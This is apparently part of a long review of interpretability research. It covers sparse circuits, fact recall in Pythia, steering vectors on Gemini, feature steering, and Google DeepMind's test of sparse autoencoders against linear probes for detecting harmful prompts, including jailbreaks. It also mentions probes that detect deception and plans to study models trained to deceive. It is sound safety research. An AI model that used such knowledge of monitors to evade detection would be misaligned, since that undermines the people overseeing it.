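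The models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary ones of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to reach the frontier. On more complex tasks, concepts were somewhat spread across neurons that also did other jobs. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a summary for general readers, calls the work "a very ambitious bet". Leo Gao, the lead author, wrote in a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, that he sees having to train special models as a drawback, but that the team accepts it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

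In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a researcher on Anthropic's fellowship programme soon tested how far to trust those circuits. The researcher reproduced the main results on models trained on simple stories, then applied the deletion procedure to a nonsense task in which a sentence about a girl had to end in "when" and a sentence about a boy in "is". The procedure found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate, although there was no reason for the model to have learned such a rule.

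In a more sensible task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. The researcher extracted circuits using only sentences about a boy and a girl, then tested them on sentences about two boys or two girls. The full model got 81% of the new sentences right, but many of the circuits got almost all of them wrong. These circuits failed because they chose the pronoun for the opposite of the second person's gender, a shortcut the full model could not have been using. The researcher blamed the deletion procedure and drew no conclusion about sparse training.

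Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights instead of circuits. They removed one weight at a time, noted where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters. When they scored each rule on the text it came from, the rules passed for 21% of the nonzero weights in a sparse model and 13% in an ordinary model of the same architecture. When they required the rules to hold up reliably on ten batches of new text, the figures fell to 9.6% and 1.5%. For OpenAI's sparse model, the figure on this stricter test was 15%. The stricter test strengthened the case for designing models to be readable, but most of the sparse models' nonzero weights still had no short description that worked.

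Ordinary neurons may also be more useful for interpretability than Anthropic feared in 2022. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu et al., 2026) reports that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models are as sparse a basis as the latents of sparse autoencoders.

### How a model recalls an athlete's sport

Google DeepMind's interpretability team studied superposition in a model that had not been simplified for the purpose. Neel Nanda led the project, called Fact Finding, and the team published it as a series of five forum posts in December 2023. They wanted to find a computation spread over many neurons and explain it down to the individual weights. They chose factual recall because a model always has more facts to learn, which makes it useful to store them compactly.

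The researchers studied how Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, recalls whether each of 1,500 athletes plays baseball, basketball or American football. A typical prompt was "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which the model should complete with "basketball". Many people are called Michael or Jordan, so the model has to combine the two tokens before it can look up the sport.

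In broad outline, the team found that the first two attention layers copy the "Michael" token to the position of "Jordan" and add the two together. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the sum into new activations, from which a linear probe can read the athlete's sport. Later attention heads carry the sport to the end of the prompt, where the model uses it. To confirm that those five MLP layers look up the sport, the team removed one of the other early MLP layers and all the later attention layers from that part of the computation, and a probe could still recover the sport.

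The team called the output of these layers a multi-token embedding. A language model has a table that gives each single token its starting activations, and the early layers in effect extend that table to names made of several tokens. The entry for "Michael Jordan" records his sport and presumably whatever other facts the model stores about him.

The team could not explain how the five MLP layers produce the right entry. In the simplest explanation they tried, individual neurons recognise a full name and write out the sport in one step. The team tested this by comparing each neuron's response to "Michael Jordan" with its responses to names such as "Keith Jordan" and "Michael Smith". If the neurons that write out the sport did all the combining of first name and surname, their inputs would be the sum of a first-name effect and a surname effect. But the inputs already depended a good deal on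 the combination of the two names, so neurons in earlier layers must have done some of the combining.

A second idea, "hash and lookup", was that the first few MLP layers give every name an arbitrary code, or hash, with similar names getting unrelated codes, and the later ones match the codes to sports. A pure hash discards any pattern in its inputs, so a probe for the sport of unfamiliar athletes, applied partway through the process, should have done no better than guessing. Instead, its accuracy rose steadily through the layers that were supposed to be hashing. The team rejected the strong version of the idea and suspected that a weaker version was partly true, but found that very hard to prove or disprove.

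In hindsight, the team did not find the failure surprising. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help predict which sport George Brett plays, so the model has to memorise each case. Researchers can look inside a network for the steps of a rule, but a memorised list has no such steps, and training can store it in many different tangled ways. The team also trained small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of whole numbers, and found them no easier to interpret even with complete control of the data. The posts left out most of these experiments.

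The data were also limited, because 1,500 facts cannot determine the behaviour of the roughly 50,000 neurons in the five MLP layers. The team studied only one kind of fact. They expected other simple facts about people and things to work similarly, but were less sure about questions that take several steps of reasoning.

After six to seven person-months of full-time work, the team had "essentially given up". They said the result should lower hopes of fully reverse-engineering a model, which would mean explaining everything it does in terms of its weights. They did not become much more pessimistic about interpretability as a whole. Researchers could treat the early layers as a lookup table, reading its entries without explaining how it works inside, and concentrate on how later layers use them. The team expected to find most of the reasoning that matters for safety in those later layers.

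Whether that is enough depends on how much dangerous behaviour relies on memorisation. One reader of the posts hoped that researchers could recognise a dangerous process by the circuits that act on facts, even without knowing how the model stores the facts or what all of them are. The reader doubted that sparse autoencoders would help with one-off memorised strings, which have no internal structure to find. The team had not tried sparse autoencoders, but guessed that the autoencoders might show what the layers represent without explaining how the weights compute it.

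Nanda later reviewed the project. He still thought the idea had been good at the time, but wrote, "I consider our results fairly negative", and concluded that researchers should look for other approaches. He thought this lesson had improved his later work, but was unsure how many people outside his own circle it had influenced. He also thought the project had taken much longer than it should have. In December 2025 his team moved away from full reverse-engineering as a goal.

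### Steering Gemini

Some researchers try to change a model's behavior by editing its activations without first explaining them. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that they add to the activations at one layer while the model runs. If a token's activations are (2.0, −1.0, 0.5) and the vector is (0.1, 0.3, −0.2), the next layer receives (2.1, −0.7, 0.3). The right vector can, for example, make a model more cheerful or more likely to refuse a request without changing its weights.

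The simplest way to compute a steering vector is to average the activations on examples of the behaviour you want, then subtract the average on examples of the behaviour you don't want. This had worked well on Gemini 1.0, but early evidence suggested that it did not work as well on Gemini 1.5. Alex Turner, Mark Kurzeja and others at Google DeepMind therefore used BiDPO, which finds the vector by training.

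Each training example is a question with a right answer and a wrong one. The algorithm adds the vector to the model's activations and measures how much more probability the model assigns to the right answer than to the wrong one. It then adjusts the numbers in the vector to widen that gap. It also trains the vector to have the opposite effect when subtracted, so adding it is meant to make the model more truthful and subtracting it less truthful. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. The team used 256 of them for training and another 256 to check the results.

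The team hoped steering vectors would score better than prompting or ordinary training. They also hoped that a vector would need only a few dozen examples, and that engineers could make one quickly when a new problem appeared, such as a newly spreading jailbreak.

Steering worked well at first. On the first version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a steering vector trained on 256 questions and answers raised the TruthfulQA score by 16 percentage points, while putting the same questions and answers into the prompt as examples raised it by 4. Training the vector for one step on a single question raised the score by more than 10 points. A Google group that wanted to use the method strongly preferred a steered model to one with written instructions.

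Then Google released a second version of Gemini 1.5, and nearly all the promising results reversed. The table lists TruthfulQA scores for both versions. LoRA is a common form of finetuning that takes little compute and trains a small set of extra weights.

| Method | First version of Gemini 1.5 | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 74.6% | 75% |
| 256 examples in the prompt | 78.8% | 95% |
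| BiDPO steering vector | about 91% | 92.6% |
| LoRA finetuning | about 92% | at least 95% |

The new model was much better at learning from examples in its prompt, so the baseline rose by 16 points and overtook steering, which had not got worse. Turner and Kurzeja concluded that the first version had been unusually poor at learning from examples, and that they could have saved a lot of time by noticing this. LoRA had been slightly ahead of steering even on the first version. On the second, it gained 13 points from 16 questions, which removed much of steering's supposed advantage with small amounts of data. Training on a single question no longer helped steering at all.

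The gap between 92.6% and 95% is only about six of the 256 answers, so it would be fairer to call the result a tie than a defeat, though a tie is still a negative result by Karl and colleagues' definition. Using a vector keeps the prompt much shorter than including 256 examples, but so does LoRA.

One apparent early success came from a labelling error. The team had also tried the vector on HaluEval, which tests whether a model can recognise a made-up answer, and the score on one part had risen from 25% to 56%. This seemed to show that the vector improved truthfulness in general, but the team then discovered that their labels were reversed, so the model had earned points for its errors. If each question had two options, the true score had fallen from 75% to 44%, and the starting score of 25%, far worse than guessing, should have looked suspicious. The team concluded that the vectors had at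 best left performance on HaluEval unchanged.

Steering also stopped improving the answers Gemini wrote in its own words. On TruthfulQA questions, a larger Gemini model had preferred the first version's steered answers 56.6% of the time. Steering made the second version's answers slightly worse, which the researchers confirmed by rating pairs of answers blind. The group inside Google came to prefer written instructions instead. The team also came to think that the multiple-choice forms of TruthfulQA and HaluEval were poor tests. The vector might have taught Gemini to spot superficial patterns in TruthfulQA's answers, in which case even the original gain was weak evidence of improved truthfulness.

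The team wrote that they should have read a representative sample of every dataset by hand and checked whether each "correct" answer made sense, which would have exposed the reversed labels. They also should have tested longer answers sooner. With only 256 questions for checking, they could not distinguish improvements of less than about 10 points from noise, so they could not find small gains and build on them. They lost several days and some results to changes in their underlying software, which automatic tests could have prevented. They had not kept complete results for prompting on the first version, so they could not later plot the full comparison with the baseline that ended the project.

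In his forum announcement with Kurzeja, Turner called the result "largely negative" and credited Ryan Greenblatt, a sceptical safety researcher who had predicted it better than Turner had. Turner recalled in a comment that losing a bet was the most painful part, and that everything became easier once he had said aloud that he was wrong. The team remained interested in conditional steering, which applies the vector only when it is relevant, partly because ordinary steering had lowered Gemini's scores on a general knowledge test when the model reasoned before answering.

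### Steering with named features

Three months before the Gemini report, Anthropic published mixed results on a related technique in *Evaluating feature steering* (2024). The company's researchers had used a sparse autoencoder to find features in Claude 3 Sonnet, each a direction in the model's activations with a label such as "Golden Gate Bridge". When they turned that feature up, the model talked about the bridge. Examples like this suggested that adjusting features could control a model precisely, and the paper tested this quantitatively.

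Researchers chose 29 features related to social bias and political views, and turned each one up or down on a scale from −20 to 20. Between −5 and 5, the model kept most of its general knowledge. Beyond that range its scores dropped sharply, and at the extremes it could become unusable. The researchers were surprised that the safe range was the same for all 29 features.

Within that range, the features had effects, but their labels did not reliably predict them. Turning up a feature labelled "Gender bias awareness" increased the model's measured gender bias by 10% and its age bias by 13%. Turning up a feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-abortion answers by 50%, but it also raised the share of anti-immigration answers by about 22%, compared with 4% for a feature about immigration. The labels came from the text that activates a feature, and the researchers pointed out that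 this need not match what the model does when the feature is turned up.

The best results came from features for neutrality and multiple perspectives, which tended to reduce bias in all nine categories of a standard test. Turning up the multiple-perspectives feature cut age bias by 17% without reducing accuracy. The researchers did not compare feature steering with vectors made from labelled examples. In a small side experiment, they found that written instructions changed the model's political answers about as effectively as the features did, with about as many side effects, but they warned that this needed more study. This is weaker evidence than the Gemini comparison, but it supports the same conclusion, since feature steering takes a lot of resources to set up and had shown no clear advantage over asking the model.

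In January 2025, *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a mainly Stanford study, made a broader comparison of steering methods. It tested them on two open Google models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts for each layer studied. A language model gave each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the user's instructions and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. A fluent answer about the Golden Gate Bridge would therefore score zero if the user had asked about tax and the answer ignored the question.

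Prompting was the best method for steering, and finetuning came second. The only other method that came close was one Wu and colleagues introduced, which learns a direction from labelled examples. Sparse autoencoders were not competitive at steering or at the separate task of detecting whether a concept was present in a text. One of the best methods for detection was the simple difference between two averages.

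## Google DeepMind's test of sparse autoencoders, March 2025

While Wu and colleagues compared steering methods at Stanford, Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Unlike a linear probe, a sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions at once without any labels, and researchers work out afterwards what each one means. It has two parts. The encoder takes a token's activations, x, and computes a strength for every latent, using much the same formula as a probe:

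z = f(W_enc·x + b_enc)

Each row of W_enc is a list of weights for one latent, b_enc adds a fixed number to each score, and f sets low scores to zero, so that most latents stay off. The decoder holds the dictionary, in which each latent has an entry as long as x. It multiplies every entry by that latent's strength and adds up the results to get x̂, an approximate copy of the original activations:

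x̂ = W_dec·z + b_dec

Training adjusts both parts to make this quantity small:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of active latents)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and its copy. The second adds a penalty of λ, which researchers choose, for each latent in use. Many versions penalize the total strength of the latents instead, but Google DeepMind's version penalizes their number.

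Suppose the activations are only two numbers and the dictionary has three entries, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The activations (3, 4) equal both 3A + 4B and 5C. Training favours 5C because it needs one latent instead of two.

Now suppose the activations are (3, 4.2). A and B together can still copy them exactly. C alone, at strength 5, gives (3, 4), with a squared error of 0.04. If λ is 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 for the exact copy and 0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14 for the rough one. Training therefore favors the rough copy, which omits the extra 0.2 in the second activation. That does no harm if the 0.2 was noise, but it might have been a faint trace of something someone later wants to detect.

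Real dictionaries are much larger. For *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues trained dictionaries with 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B, or 32 for every number in the model's activations. That is too many to label by hand, so researchers usually show a language model the passages that activate a latent most strongly and ask it what the passages have in common.

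### Why labs invested, and why they could not keep score

The wave of interest in sparse autoencoders began in October 2023, when Anthropic used one to extract a large number of readable features from a one-layer model. In May 2024 the company repeated this on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model, with dictionaries of up to 34 million features. Some features responded to the same idea in several languages and in images. In their report on Anthropic's interpretability site, Transformer Circuits Thread, the researchers also listed features that seemed directly relevant to safety, such as ones for deception, power-seeking and security flaws in code. They warned against reading too much into these features, since a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

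OpenAI then trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4, and Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for its open Gemma models. When Google DeepMind's interpretability team published its 2024 progress update, its two main goals were to study the basic science of sparse autoencoders and to scale them to larger models.

Sparse autoencoders were attractive for safety work because they might reveal something nobody had thought to look for. Nanda, who led the team, later said that people had at first also hoped the autoencoders would separate each concept clearly and, ideally, give a complete breakdown of what the model represents. Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, connected these hopes with "enumerative safety", a plan that depends on an exhaustive and highly accurate account of a model's computation.

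Nobody has a list of the true concepts inside a language model to check a dictionary against, so researchers relied on indirect measures, mainly the reconstruction error, the number of active latents and how well the labels fitted. A bad dictionary can score well on all of these. Smith and colleagues describe an extreme case in which most latents stand for particular pairs of words and are easy to label, while a few unreadable latents account for nearly all of what the dictionary captures. The average label would still score very well, so they recommend giving more weight to latents that fire often.

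Korznikov and colleagues later measured how misleading the reconstruction error can be. They built artificial activations, each 100 numbers long, from 3,200 features they had chosen, with about 20 present at a time. Some features were far more common than others, as in real text. Four leading designs of sparse autoencoder each reproduced about 71% of the variation in these activations. But three of them found only 7–9% of the features, almost all among the most common, and the best found 43%.

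They then trained autoencoders on real models with parts of each autoencoder held at or near random values. These versions scored 0.87 for how well their latents could be labelled, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and the gap was about as small on tests of probing and editing. A good score on the usual tests was therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder had learned much.

### A task with an answer key

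Smith and colleagues reasoned that if sparse autoencoders would one day help with ambitious goals, the tools should already make something possible. They wanted a task that was defined without reference to interpretability, that other people cared about, and on which sparse autoencoders had a good chance of succeeding. They chose detecting harmful intent in a user's prompt, with an out-of-distribution test.

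The label depended on what the user wanted, so a harmful request counted as harmful even if a jailbreak got the model to answer it. For training, the team took harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing refusals, and harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. It added jailbreaks to some of the harmful requests. It also put alarming text inside some harmless requests, for example by asking how many words the text contained, so that a detector could not succeed just by reacting to alarming words.

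The out-of-distribution set used different sources, including harmless prompts that models often refuse by mistake, and different jailbreaks and harmless disguises. When a type of jailbreak came in several strengths, the team put the weaker ones in the training data to make the final test harder. There were 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples from the same sources and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples.

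The team used the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and read its activations at layer 20, where probes worked most reliably. For each prompt, the team usually took a feature's highest value across all tokens. Reading only the token that marks the end of the user's message worked about as well, perhaps because the model gathers information about the whole request there.

The team compared a linear probe, which can use all the activations, with probes that could use only 1 to 50 of the autoencoder's latents. It expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar data, because that probe is trained on the labels and the autoencoder is trained without them. It expected the probes restricted to a few latents to do better on unfamiliar data.

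The team reasoned that a detector can learn quirks of its training sources as well as patterns that indicate harm in any source. They assumed that harmful intent is a fairly simple combination of a few basic concepts, and that an autoencoder would have a latent, or a small cluster of latents, for each concept. A probe limited to a few latents would then have to use the important ones, while a probe with access to everything could also learn the quirks.

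### What happened

The team scored the detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen harmful prompt higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For example, if three harmful prompts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC does not depend on the cut-off score for flagging a prompt as harmful.

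The linear probe scored 1.0 on both the training and validation data and 0.999 on the out-of-distribution data. Its success surprised the team almost as much as the autoencoders' failure did.

Probes on a single latent were much worse and could not fit the training data, although the best one came close to the linear probe in some cases after further training of the autoencoder. Probes on several latents did nearly perfectly on familiar data but distinctly worse on unfamiliar data, the opposite of the prediction. Smith and colleagues write in their summary that such a probe needs about 20 latents to fit the training set. In their detailed results, however, they report that five or more close most of the gap to the linear probe, though a small gap generally remains.

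The team worried that it had tested the autoencoders unfairly. The Gemma Scope autoencoders for chat models were trained on the chat model's activations, but on web-style text formatted as user messages. Because that text contained no real conversations, it may have lacked the concepts that matter in a chat. The team trained new autoencoders on conversations and also fine-tuned the old ones. The two approaches worked about equally well, and fine-tuning closed about half the gap to the linear probe. Restarting some latents from random values, or adding the probe's own prompts to the fine-tuning data, made no significant difference. Smith and colleagues found this curious and wondered whether their data was too noisy to show small improvements.

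Limiting a probe to a few latents could not explain the whole gap, because the autoencoder had also discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar prompts. The team tested this by training linear probes on x̂, the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations, which let the probes draw on every latent at once. This lowered the AUROC by only 0.0018 on the validation data, but on the out-of-distribution data it lowered it by 0.048 with the original autoencoder and 0.039 with a fine-tuned one. The drop of 0.048 took the AUROC from 0.999 to about 0.95, which means the detector ranked about one pair in twenty wrongly instead of about one in a thousand.

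The linear probe scored 0.999, so no other method could have beaten it by a visible margin. The team had been prepared to keep improving sparse autoencoders if they came close to the baseline while working in a different way, but the test did not produce that result.

### The flaw that a latent found

Sparse autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues find a flaw in their data. In an early version of the experiment, one of the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones responded to question marks, which led them to notice that only the harmless prompts contained questions. They also removed other formatting differences before running the comparison.

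The result is harder to interpret because the linear probe was trained on data that an autoencoder had helped to clean. Smith and colleagues acknowledged that this slightly biased the comparison against the autoencoders. They were not sure they would have noticed the flaw in the data with linear probes alone, although reading the prompts by hand would probably have revealed it.

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found that an ordinary probe can expose similar flaws. In a dataset for telling AI writing from human writing, one of the most useful latents fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. The researchers then ran a plain linear probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, and its highest scores were also on punctuation.

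Their other example was a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. A latent that seemed to detect bad grammar repeatedly conflicted with the labels, and the labels often looked wrong. The combined vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. A linear probe could find many of the same errors, but in tests on only the mislabelled sentences, the latent was considerably more accurate than the probe, which had learned from the faulty labels.

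In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a forum post about the paper, Kantamneni and Engels (2025) still called this sort of work the best current case for sparse autoencoders. The labelled latents were already available online, which made flaws considerably easier to find in practice. They also thought their simpler method would miss a flaw that was only the second or third strongest pattern in the data, since a probe gives one direction and an autoencoder gives many.

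### Other tests of the same idea

A single task might have suited linear probes. Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to deciding whether one sentence follows logically from another. They ran five standard methods on Gemma 2 9B's activations and repeated the main results on a Llama model. Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both this study and the Google DeepMind one, so the two are not independent, but this study still adds evidence from a much wider range of tasks.

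The researchers tested whether adding sparse autoencoders to the standard methods improved results. For each task, they picked the method that did best on validation data and recorded its score on separate test data, first without autoencoder probes as an option and then with them. Using separate test data keeps a method from looking good merely because someone tried many versions and reported the luckiest. With plenty of balanced data, they picked an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average performance fell slightly when these probes were an option.

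They then made the tasks harder in ways that should have favoured a small set of meaningful latents. They cut the training data to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5% of the data, and flipped up to half of the labels. Autoencoder probes gave no meaningful average improvement under any of these conditions. Probe performance rose slightly across autoencoder designs released between October 2023 and December 2024, but the trend was not statistically significant.

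On eight tasks where the test data differed in kind from the training data, the autoencoder probes often did worse than plain probes. One task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the researchers tested the probes on French translations. The latent labelled as detecting mentions of living rooms had an AUROC of 0.99 in English and 0.64 in French, and it did not fire on the French phrase. Removing latents that looked irrelevant helped two of three probes a little, but most of the loss remained. The latents were relevant to the task but detected a narrower range of text than their labels suggested.

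Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for sparse autoencoders. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained detectors for prompts about biological weapons, using the latents of autoencoders trained on extra biology text. When the detectors used each latent's highest value across the prompt, they matched or slightly beat classifiers that used raw activations on machine-written test prompts, but did worse on human-written ones. Their clearest advantage was on prompts translated into other languages or encodings, where they scored 0.96 and the raw-activation classifiers scored 0.90.

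That gain is what Smith and colleagues had hoped to see, but Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that the baseline was too weak. For the baseline, Anthropic had also taken the highest value of each raw activation across the prompt, which is a poor summary because a single raw activation rarely means anything by itself. When Kantamneni and colleagues gave their own autoencoder probes access to the whole prompt, the share of tasks those probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. When they also let the baseline use the whole prompt, by learning which tokens to attend to, the share fell to 8.7%. They could not check Anthropic's result directly because they did not have its dataset.

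Anthropic's team had itself suggested that learned pooling might improve both kinds of classifier, and it called raw activations a strong baseline. It also found that a classifier trained only on the part of the activations that the autoencoder failed to reproduce did about as well as one trained on the latents. The team did not investigate why, but one possible reason was that the training penalty makes latents too weak, which leaves a weak copy of each feature in the part that was not reproduced.

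Researchers also hoped to use latents to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, tried this on two small Gemma models with multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology. To rule out guessing, they used only questions that the model answered correctly in all 24 orders of the four options. This left 172 of 1,273 questions for one of the models.

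Switching a relevant latent off had no noticeable effect. Forcing it to a negative value whenever it fired worked, and in one case almost all the model's confidence moved from the right answer to a wrong one, with little effect on anything else. Removing more knowledge required doing this to 10 or more latents at once. At similar levels of forgetting, this damaged the model's answers on unrelated subjects more than an existing fine-tuning method did, though it seemed to damage the prediction of ordinary web text less. Farrell and colleagues concluded that either the autoencoders or the way of using them would have to change a lot. Their method also left the knowledge in the model's weights, so it could at best protect a model that users access through a company's servers.

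In the concept-detection test by Wu and colleagues, sparse autoencoders had an average AUROC of 0.695, against 0.940 for linear probes. Much of that gap came from relying on the latents' descriptions to choose one for each concept. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best latent instead, the score rose to 0.917, because the dictionary often contained a useful latent that the descriptions had failed to identify. Choosing latents this way did not improve steering, where autoencoders scored 0.165 out of a possible 2 and prompting scored 0.894.

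Smith and colleagues also cite work at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception. In that work, linear probes detected deceptive behaviour better than sparse autoencoders did.

### What the team decided

Google DeepMind's team deprioritised, for the short term, fundamental research on sparse autoencoders, meaning work on understanding and improving the method itself. The team kept autoencoders as a tool and expected them to remain useful in some situations, particularly for exploring unexplained model behaviour. It said it might return to the fundamental research if the main problems became easier to solve. It planned to study how a model changes during fine-tuning, models trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. A broader change of strategy followed in December 2025.

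Smith and colleagues thought sparse autoencoders and related techniques were unlikely to transform interpretability soon, and might never do so. They speculated that researchers had put somewhat too much into them. They did not tell others to stop, but they wanted less effort spent on getting better reconstruction with fewer latents and more on finding out why the method fails at practical tasks.

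The harmful-intent experiment was only one reason for the decision. Smith and colleagues called its result disheartening but not enough to justify a change of direction. Nanda made the same point to Marks, and admitted that it was awkward to announce a broad change of mind alongside the experiment that had affected him most emotionally. He gave weight to the failures on other tasks and to defects that researchers had found in the dictionaries. In one of these defects, called feature absorption, a specific latent takes over cases that a general one should cover. For example, a latent for animals might not fire on dogs because a dog latent fires instead, so anyone relying on the animal latent would miss the dogs.

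He was also struck by how few successes there were. One of the better ones was stopping a model from writing regular expressions, a compact notation for searching text, but this involved a simple concept and an unusual goal. Any single task might be a bad fit for sparse autoencoders, but if they were a big step forward, somebody should have found good uses without so much searching. This seems a sound reason for one team to move its effort elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence against the method itself, because researchers may have looked in the wrong places.

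The same post included a fix for latents that fire too often. Limiting the number of active latents during training controls only the average, so some latents can fire on more than a tenth of all tokens, and these are often hard to interpret. An additional penalty on frequent firing largely removed them but made reconstruction slightly worse. One reader objected that such latents might represent something real, and that splitting them up could take the dictionary further from the model's own concepts. One of the researchers agreed that this was plausible and said they would probably have checked more carefully if they had been continuing the work.

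### Would a perfect autoencoder have won?

After seeing the results, Smith and colleagues became much less sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should have beaten a linear probe on their task. Harmful intent might not be a simple combination of concepts, perhaps because the labels reflect the judgement of whoever wrote the rules. The autoencoder might have learned the concepts badly. It might also have learned misleading patterns as well as it learned useful ones, so limiting a probe to a few latents would not steer the probe towards the useful ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were true.

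Marks thought the experiment tested a different claim from the one the team had in mind, namely that a classifier generalises better when it depends on only a few sensible concepts. This claim could be false even if an autoencoder had split the activations perfectly into human concepts. He was glad the team had run the experiment, but he thought a loss to linear probes should lower people's opinion of interpretability in general rather than of sparse autoencoders in particular. He does not count a probe used only as a classifier as interpretability, since nobody learns anything from its direction.

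Marks suggested that a fairer test would let people read the labels and decide which latents a classifier may use. He and his colleagues had done this with a classifier that guessed people's professions from their biographies and had come to rely on gender. They removed the gender-related latents without needing any examples that separated gender from profession. But someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepted that this made the success less impressive.

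Nanda replied that safety teams need to detect harmful intent, so if a linear probe can find it and an autoencoder cannot, that counts against the autoencoder, whatever the reason. He would have been content with a result slightly below the probe's, but the size of the gap suggested to him that the latents did not represent the right concepts. He also said that members of his team disagreed about how much weight to give the experiment.

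One reader of the announcement objected with the example of a model that has no concept of harmful intent but does have one of "schmarmful" intent, which nearly always coincides with it. An autoencoder that found the schmarmful concept would have done its job, since the model uses that concept, but it would still lose to a probe trained on human labels. The reader proposed testing whether latents predict the model's own behavior, such as whether it will refuse. Under Kantamneni and Engels's post, another commenter granted that the results matter little to someone who wants autoencoders only for discovering unknown features, but said that a tool that captures the model's concepts and misses the ones people need is much less useful in practice.

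Nanda's argument is enough to justify using a linear probe to detect harmful prompts. He and the reader disagree about whether sparse autoencoders find what is really inside a model, and the experiment alone cannot settle that because nobody knows whether Gemma has a concept of harmful intent.

Artificial data avoids that problem because researchers choose which features it contains. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses such data to compare sparse autoencoders with linear probes at detecting features known to be present. It measures performance by F1, which is high only when a detector catches most real cases and raises few false alarms. Linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, while the best autoencoder design reached about 0.88. The gap remains even when every target is a true feature, so at least part of the shortfall comes from the autoencoders themselves.

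Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, tried to find which part of a sparse autoencoder was at fault. Its encoder uses one fixed formula, learned from training data, to decide which latents are active. An older family of methods instead searches, for each input, for the few dictionary entries that best reproduce it. The researchers tested both on artificial data in which familiar concepts appeared in new combinations, and the sparse autoencoders did badly. Keeping an autoencoder's dictionary and replacing its encoder with the search did not solve the problem, because many of the dictionary entries pointed in the wrong directions. When the researchers supplied the true dictionary, the search found the right concepts almost perfectly.

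They also showed that superposition can make linear probes fail. If a model stores a million concepts and 100 are active at once, they estimate that a search could recover the active ones from about 920 numbers, while a linear method would need about 20,000. A typical model has around 4,000. A probe can work well on familiar combinations of concepts and then fail on new ones, so in principle a good enough dictionary could beat a linear probe on unfamiliar data, as Google DeepMind's team had first predicted. But the probe for harmful intent did not fail in this way, at least on the jailbreaks the team tried.

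On real activations, the search with a learned dictionary beat standard sparse autoencoders on all eight datasets for Gemma 2 2B. It also beat probes on raw activations in Pythia-70M, a model more than a hundred times smaller than the one Google DeepMind had tested. But the older methods learned better dictionaries than autoencoders only when there were few concepts to find, and both the older methods and autoencoders failed when there were many.

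## Google DeepMind's move away from full reverse-engineering, December 2025

Nine months after its March 2025 decision about one tool, the same team dropped the goal it had hoped the tool would serve, a complete account of how a neural network computes its answers. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a forum post of 1 December 2025, describes a year-long move from that goal to more limited work that ends in a practical test. One of the objections it answers is "Aren't you just giving up?" The reply begins with "Maybe?" and concedes that the team was giving up on complete reverse-engineering. The team kept its underlying aim, which was for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can do with their minds) to go well.

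The team had already lowered its hopes in 2023, when it failed to explain how a model stores which sport each athlete plays. In July 2025, Nanda told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that he had gone from seeing his field as a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal".

### Why the team lost hope in complete explanations

The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and now said it had made significant tactical errors. It had ranked designs by how accurately they copied a model's activations with a given number of active latents. A perfect copy would have been a great result, but nobody expected one or could say what a slightly better imperfect copy would let researchers do. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after the announcement, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of 2024.

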